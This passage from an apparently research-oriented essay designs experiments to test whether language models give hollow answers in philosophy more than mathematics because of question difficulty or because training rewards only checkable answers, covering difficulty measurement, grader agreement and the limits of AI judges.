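The share of that last gap that difficulty explains depends on which subject's mix of hard and easy questions is used for both. If 80% of the mathematics questions had been hard too, the mathematics total would have been 49%, leaving 9 points unexplained. If only 10% of the philosophy questions had been hard, the philosophy total would have been 33.5%, leaving 23 points unexplained. Researchers should therefore report the gap at each level of difficulty instead of one adjusted number.

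With these rates, a study also needs far fewer answers if it uses the easy questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 30% at the usual level of significance, it needs about 35 answers in each subject. To detect the difference between 60% and 65%, it needs nearly 1,500 in each, and an expert has to read every one.

### Measuring difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty is how long an expert takes. An expert in mathematics has finished when there is a proof that others accept, but an expert in philosophy has finished when he or she feels satisfied, so a hasty expert makes a philosophical question look easy. Cooper and colleagues report that judging a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, but this is the time to a first rating. Cooper later double-checked most of her ratings on a test set of 52 critiques, and their average distance from the group's final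 verdict fell from 0.123 to 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. A better measure would be the time an expert needs to reach a rating that holds up when rechecked, though collecting it would take more expert time.

Researchers can also measure a question's difficulty by who answers it correctly. A question that most first-year students get right is easier than one that most doctoral students get wrong. Without an answer key, somebody has to decide which students succeeded, and the measure is only as reliable as that person's judgment.

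Students' results are a better measure of a question's difficulty than their teachers' estimates. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, had three professors estimate what percentage of students would correctly answer true-or-false exam questions about machine learning. The professors had only a limited ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, and Google's Gemini 2.5 did better. If professors struggle with this even for true-or-false questions, a philosopher's guess about an essay question deserves little trust.

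Test designers usually combine many people's results by means of item response theory, which gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that a person whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of success, and that a, the question's "discrimination", determines how sharply that chance changes around b. If a is 1, someone with ability one unit above b succeeds 73% of the time, and someone one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. If a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

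Fitting the formula requires answers marked right or wrong, usually a lot of them. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) fits it to 1.7 million student responses to 2,548 school problems, and notes that low discrimination often comes from guessing or ambiguous wording. In philosophy, if better philosophers are no more likely than worse ones to give the answer graders count as right, a is also close to zero. The formula then predicts roughly the same chance of success for everybody, and b no longer measures difficulty.

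Many researchers use language models as test-takers because they are cheap. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get it wrong, and stresses that the result depends on which models are in the group. Models with heavy training in mathematics will make mathematics look easy, so using this measure to compare mathematics with philosophy is circular. Asking one model many times doesn't help much either. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated answers reduce noise but don't add independent respondents.

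The test-takers should therefore be people, and some of them should attempt both subjects. Suppose half of a group of mathematics doctoral students solve one problem and half of a group of philosophy doctoral students solve another. The two problems are equally hard only if the groups are equally able and well trained, which is hard to establish. Students on joint degrees in the two subjects could answer both sets of questions, which would put the questions on one scale of difficulty, but these students may be unusually good at the formal parts of philosophy.

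### Difficulty without an answer key

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture, because they don't know the right answers or who is well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement. Suppose two people each know the answers to 80% of a set of true-or-false questions and guess the rest. Both know the answer 64% of the time. On the other 36%, at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time by chance, and they agree on 82% of the questions overall. With three or more people, a researcher can use the agreement rates to estimate how much each person knows, then give the better informed more weight when estimating the answers. *Maximum Likelihood Item Easiness Models for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (France and Batchelder, 2014) extended this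 family of models to estimate how easy each question is.

The reference article *Cultural consensus theory* explains that the method assumes people answer independently and that one shared set of answers exists. Philosophers who disagree about the correct moral theory violate the second assumption, and the method could score a well-informed minority as ignorant. So it can't measure how hard a big question is to settle, but it could still measure how hard an argument is to judge, since people who disagree about the conclusion can agree about whether the argument is good.

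Other methods measure how uncertain an answer looks. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) score the plausibility of several candidate answers and treat a question as harder when plausibility is spread more evenly among them. Their estimates agreed well with human judgments of difficulty on ordinary question-answering datasets. In philosophy, the method would rate contested questions as hard whether or not they are. It could also rate a trick question as easy, because one wrong answer looks far more plausible than the others.

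A simpler option is to ask which of two questions is harder. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a test by Raina and Gales in which ChatGPT-3.5 compared 658 reading-comprehension questions in pairs. The resulting order correlated at 0.40 with the questions' real difficulty, against 0.18 when questions were rated one at a time. Philosophers could compare questions this way without an answer key, but a correlation of 0.40 is modest, and a question can look much harder than it is.

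Every measure of difficulty has a weakness, so researchers could keep only questions on which several measures roughly agree. They should then measure the chosen questions again with new people, which would reveal any mismatch that luck hid the first time. Suppose philosophy questions take an hour on average and mathematics questions ten minutes, and a researcher picks questions from each subject that took 20 minutes. Measured times depend partly on luck, so some of the chosen philosophy questions will have looked quicker than they really are, because an expert happened to see the point at once, and some of the mathematics questions will have looked slower. The chosen philosophy questions are then still harder on average, and a gap in hollow output could wrongly seem to support the training-signal view.

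### Crossing difficulty with checkability

Matching alone can't show whether checks matter, because most of the mathematics questions would still be checkable and most of the philosophy questions would not. A better design includes both kinds of question in both subjects, at two levels of difficulty. That makes eight groups, or cells. Ideally, the checkable and uncheckable questions should also share their subject matter:

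| | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mathematics | Is n² + n even for every whole number n? | Which of two ways of generalising this fact is more worth studying? |
| Hard mathematics | Is this lemma from an unpublished paper true? | How important is the conjecture that the lemma would help to prove? |
| Easy philosophy | Does this conclusion follow from these premises? | Does this objection miss the author's point? |
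| Hard philosophy | Can any way of ranking populations satisfy all of these axioms? | Which of the axioms should we give up? |

Every question should ask for a short written argument, because a bare "yes" can hardly be hollow, even when it is wrong. A proof or a counterexample settles each question in the checkable column. An uncheckable question counts as "easy" if experts quickly agree about which arguments work, even though no program can mark them.

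For the hard checkable question in philosophy, the model should have to prove an impossibility theorem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several in population ethics, which show that no ranking of possible populations can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. A test should use new lists of axioms, because models have probably read the published theorems. The researchers should choose the axioms themselves, because a model that chooses its own can include one that yields the impossibility by itself, which makes the proof valid but trivial.

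Mathematicians judge the importance of conjectures whenever they decide what to work on or which papers to publish, so the task can reasonably be part of a mathematics test. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) finds that their judgments of interest are largely shared and that subfields don't have separate standards, so experts might agree well enough to grade the arguments. It also warns that a language model's judgment of a theorem may only reflect recall of the theorem's fame, so the conjectures should be new.

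There is also evidence that mathematicians value things that nobody can reduce to a checklist. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of system for predicting which texts people reward, such as the answers that users accept on a mathematics forum. The first used computer programs, the second added written criteria for a language model to apply, and the third also learned directly from the texts and people's choices. In mathematics, the second system fell short of the third by 8 to 26%, depending on the task. The shortfall was largest in peer review and creative writing. So checkability is a matter of degree, even within mathematics, although the texts people reward are not always the soundest ones.

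The next table gives the share of hollow answers that each view predicts. It assumes that researchers measured difficulty on people beforehand.

| Cell | Difficulty view | Training-signal view |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, checkable mathematics | Low | Low |
| Easy, checkable philosophy | Low | Low, if training on similar checks carries over |
| Easy, uncheckable mathematics | Low | Higher |
| Easy, uncheckable philosophy | Low | Higher |
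| Hard, checkable mathematics | High | Low where the model sometimes succeeded in training, otherwise possibly high |
| Hard, checkable philosophy | High | The same, but only if training included such problems or carries over to them |
| Hard, uncheckable mathematics | High | High |
| Hard, uncheckable philosophy | High | High |

The usual comparison between calculus exercises and essays on free will covers only the first and last rows, where both views predict the same result. Their predictions differ most clearly for easy questions whose answers can't be checked. Hard questions with checkable answers are less decisive, because the training-signal view also predicts that answers can be hollow when a problem never produced a useful reward.

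The results might fit neither view. If philosophy turned out hollower than mathematics in all four pairs of cells, the cause would be something about the subject itself. Pretraining data may contain far more bad philosophy than bad mathematics. If answers were hollow mainly when a question was both hard and uncheckable, the two factors would matter mainly in combination, and it would be a mistake to single out either as the cause.

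In every cell, the model should also have the same time to reason, the same length limit and the same permission to abstain, and the questions should be equally precise. Researchers should count abstentions separately, since a model that can't answer may be more likely to abstain in one subject than in the other.

### Who decides that an answer is hollow

The graders have to be experts, and they shouldn't know who or what wrote an answer. Hiding this is hard. Cooper and colleagues didn't tell their raters the source of each critique, but found it was often obvious when a language model had written it. One remedy is to include some answers by people, rewrite every answer in the same plain style, and then check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed a step.

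Experts usually agree on whether a mathematical proof is correct. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges agree about 90% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so this rate implies that each errs about 5% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake.

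Philosophers can also reach substantial agreement, but it takes longer. On the 52 critiques in Cooper and colleagues' test set, each rater's first ratings differed from the group's final verdict by an average of 0.08 to 0.13. GPT-5's differed by 0.17. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The three exceptions concerned what a text meant, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the author had already taken the objection into account. These raters were working on the same project, so philosophers with less in common might agree less.

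How much graders agree depends a great deal on what they are asked. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional editors judged whether news articles and short answers were "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI text. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is uncommon, but a measure that corrects for this was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21. The same editors agreed much better about which passages were at fault. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's.

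Graders could therefore mark every claim or step that they think survives careful reading, and an answer would count as hollow if they marked nothing. They should not start by asking "Is this hollow?" Specific yes-or-no questions seem to improve agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, two experts who judged whether a response met particular criteria reached a kappa of 0.59. That is only moderate agreement, but it is far better than the editors reached when judging "slop".

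Careless grading could also create a gap between the subjects, as another invented example shows. Suppose 5% of easy answers are hollow in both subjects, and graders misjudge 5% of the answers in mathematics and 20% in philosophy, making errors in both directions. They would report that 9.5% of the mathematics answers and 23% of the philosophy answers are hollow. On hard questions, where 60% of the answers are hollow, the same error rates would give 59% and 56%. Disagreement among philosophers would produce a false gap on the easy questions, where the two views differ most.

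Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the graders are wrong. To find out, they could mix in sound arguments, along with copies in which a confident assertion replaces the decisive step. If the graders miss 20% of the altered copies and wrongly flag 20% of the originals, an observed rate of 23% corresponds to a true rate of (23% − 20%) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.2), or 5%.

### Why AI judges are not enough

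Language models could grade thousands of answers cheaply, but a study of fiction shows that their grades can be badly wrong. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from an older or less specialised model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English or psychology chose the better story overall and on five aspects of psychological depth, without knowing which model had written which.

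The students hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, averaged 0.070, and two students made the same choice only 54% of the time. They don't seem to have been careless, because they were unanimous about three pairs of stories and their choices were consistent with their own priorities. Some valued engaging stories more, for example, while others weighed several qualities at once. The students chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time.

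The AI judge, a group of language models, scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs. For the DeepSeek stories, it favoured the reasoning model 95% of the time, while the students slightly preferred the other model. Yet the judge had passed a reasonable test, since its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of an earlier set of stories. It tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but this can't fully explain the results, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length.

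Depth in a story differs from substance in an argument, and philosophers judging whether an objection works would probably agree more than students choosing between two competent stories. But a study of hollowness faces a similar risk. If an AI judge favors the style of reasoning models, its scores could suggest that RLVR improves philosophy when the training has only changed the prose. This could happen even if the judge has a good record on older texts, so researchers would have to compare its judgments with those of experts on the study's own answers, separately for each cell.

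AI judges are more reliable in mathematics than in philosophy, but not enough to be used alone. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's scores correlated at 0.87 with human experts' scores across 170 models, and the researchers still recommend human checking. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems. GPT-5 accepted seven, all of which had critical errors. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison did not fix this.

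Judges also have more trouble catching the mistakes of stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematical solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. These judges are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are presumably better, but the models they have to check have presumably improved too.

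Using AI to assist human graders is more promising. For most of the Open Proof Corpus, a model gave the judges a summary of each proof and its possible flaws, without a verdict. The judges said this made them faster and more accurate, and their agreement with the model's own verdicts didn't increase significantly.

### Is the lack of a check just another kind of difficulty?

Some would object to matching questions for difficulty at all. They would argue that philosophy is hard partly because nobody can check the answers, so matching removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. A study of whether smoking shortens lives would have the same problem if it compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs.

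Without a way to check their answers, experts find it harder to discard failed ideas, so they take longer and more of them go wrong. Researchers would use both the time taken and the number of errors to measure difficulty. If experts can still answer a philosophy question in ten minutes, it must be unusually simple in other ways, and we may learn little about ordinary philosophy from a model's success on it.

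Research on models gives the objection some support. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that models generally checked solutions more accurately on the problems they could solve more often. Zhou and colleagues found one reason for this. A model checking a solution often works out its own answer and compares the two, so on hard problems it may reject a correct solution because its own answer is wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

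The cell for easy, uncheckable questions is also open to doubt. If experts agree on the answers within minutes, a developer could pay them for their verdicts and use these as an answer key, so the questions would be uncheckable only until someone paid for the verdicts.

But a hard problem can have a solution that is easy to check. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, while checking the completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers in 27 rows, columns and boxes. In 3SAT, another of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the solver must set switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. With 40 switches there are about a trillion possible settings, but checking one only means reading through the conditions once.

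Without a reference book, checking the answer to a factual question, such as when a treaty was signed, takes the same knowledge as giving one, however easy the question is. Lu and colleagues contrast Sudoku, where a solution is easier to check than to find, with multiplying two matrices, where they see no shortcut for checking the result. (Mathematicians know a quick randomised check, but a model asked to mark an answer may not use it.) Relative to how often they solved the problems, models checked solutions more accurately in logic and mathematics than in subjects that depend on knowledge.

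Philosophy contains similar cases. An impossibility theorem can take years to find, but a reader can check the finished proof line by line. Conversely, experts can quickly see that an objection doesn't address the view it attacks, but no program can certify this. Developers could turn such questions into training material by paying experts, but until they do, the questions remain a fair test of what models learn without expert feedback. The study of models under pressure from users also varied how much work it took to check an answer, while keeping every answer verifiable.

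The objection is much stronger for the biggest questions, such as whether we have free will, because nobody can find a question that has an answer key but is otherwise the same. Matching may be unable to separate the two causes for such questions, and a result from easier philosophy might not carry over to them.

The objection also conflates two kinds of check. A thinker can use the first kind while working on a question, and without it the question is harder for people and models alike. The training-signal view is about the second kind, which a developer uses to reward answers during training. This second kind doesn't affect how long a human philosopher takes, so it isn't part of the question's intrinsic difficulty.

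Researchers can therefore keep the questions the same and change only how answers are checked during training. They could train two copies of an open model on the same mathematics problems, rewarding one according to an answer key or proof checker and the other according to a judge's preferences, with the key hidden. They would then give both copies the same new problems and have experts read the failed attempts. Because the problems are identical, they could be harder for one copy only in the sense that its training had left it less able to solve them. As with the imagined models trained on final answers and on complete proofs, the useful comparison is between failed attempts at problems that neither copy can solve.

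A similar experiment in philosophy could reward one copy according to experts' step-by-step judgments and the other according to lay readers' preferences. Its results would be harder to interpret because the experts' judgments are fallible. In both experiments, the starting model should have had as little RLVR as possible, which is hard to guarantee now that developers often include text written by reasoning models in pretraining.
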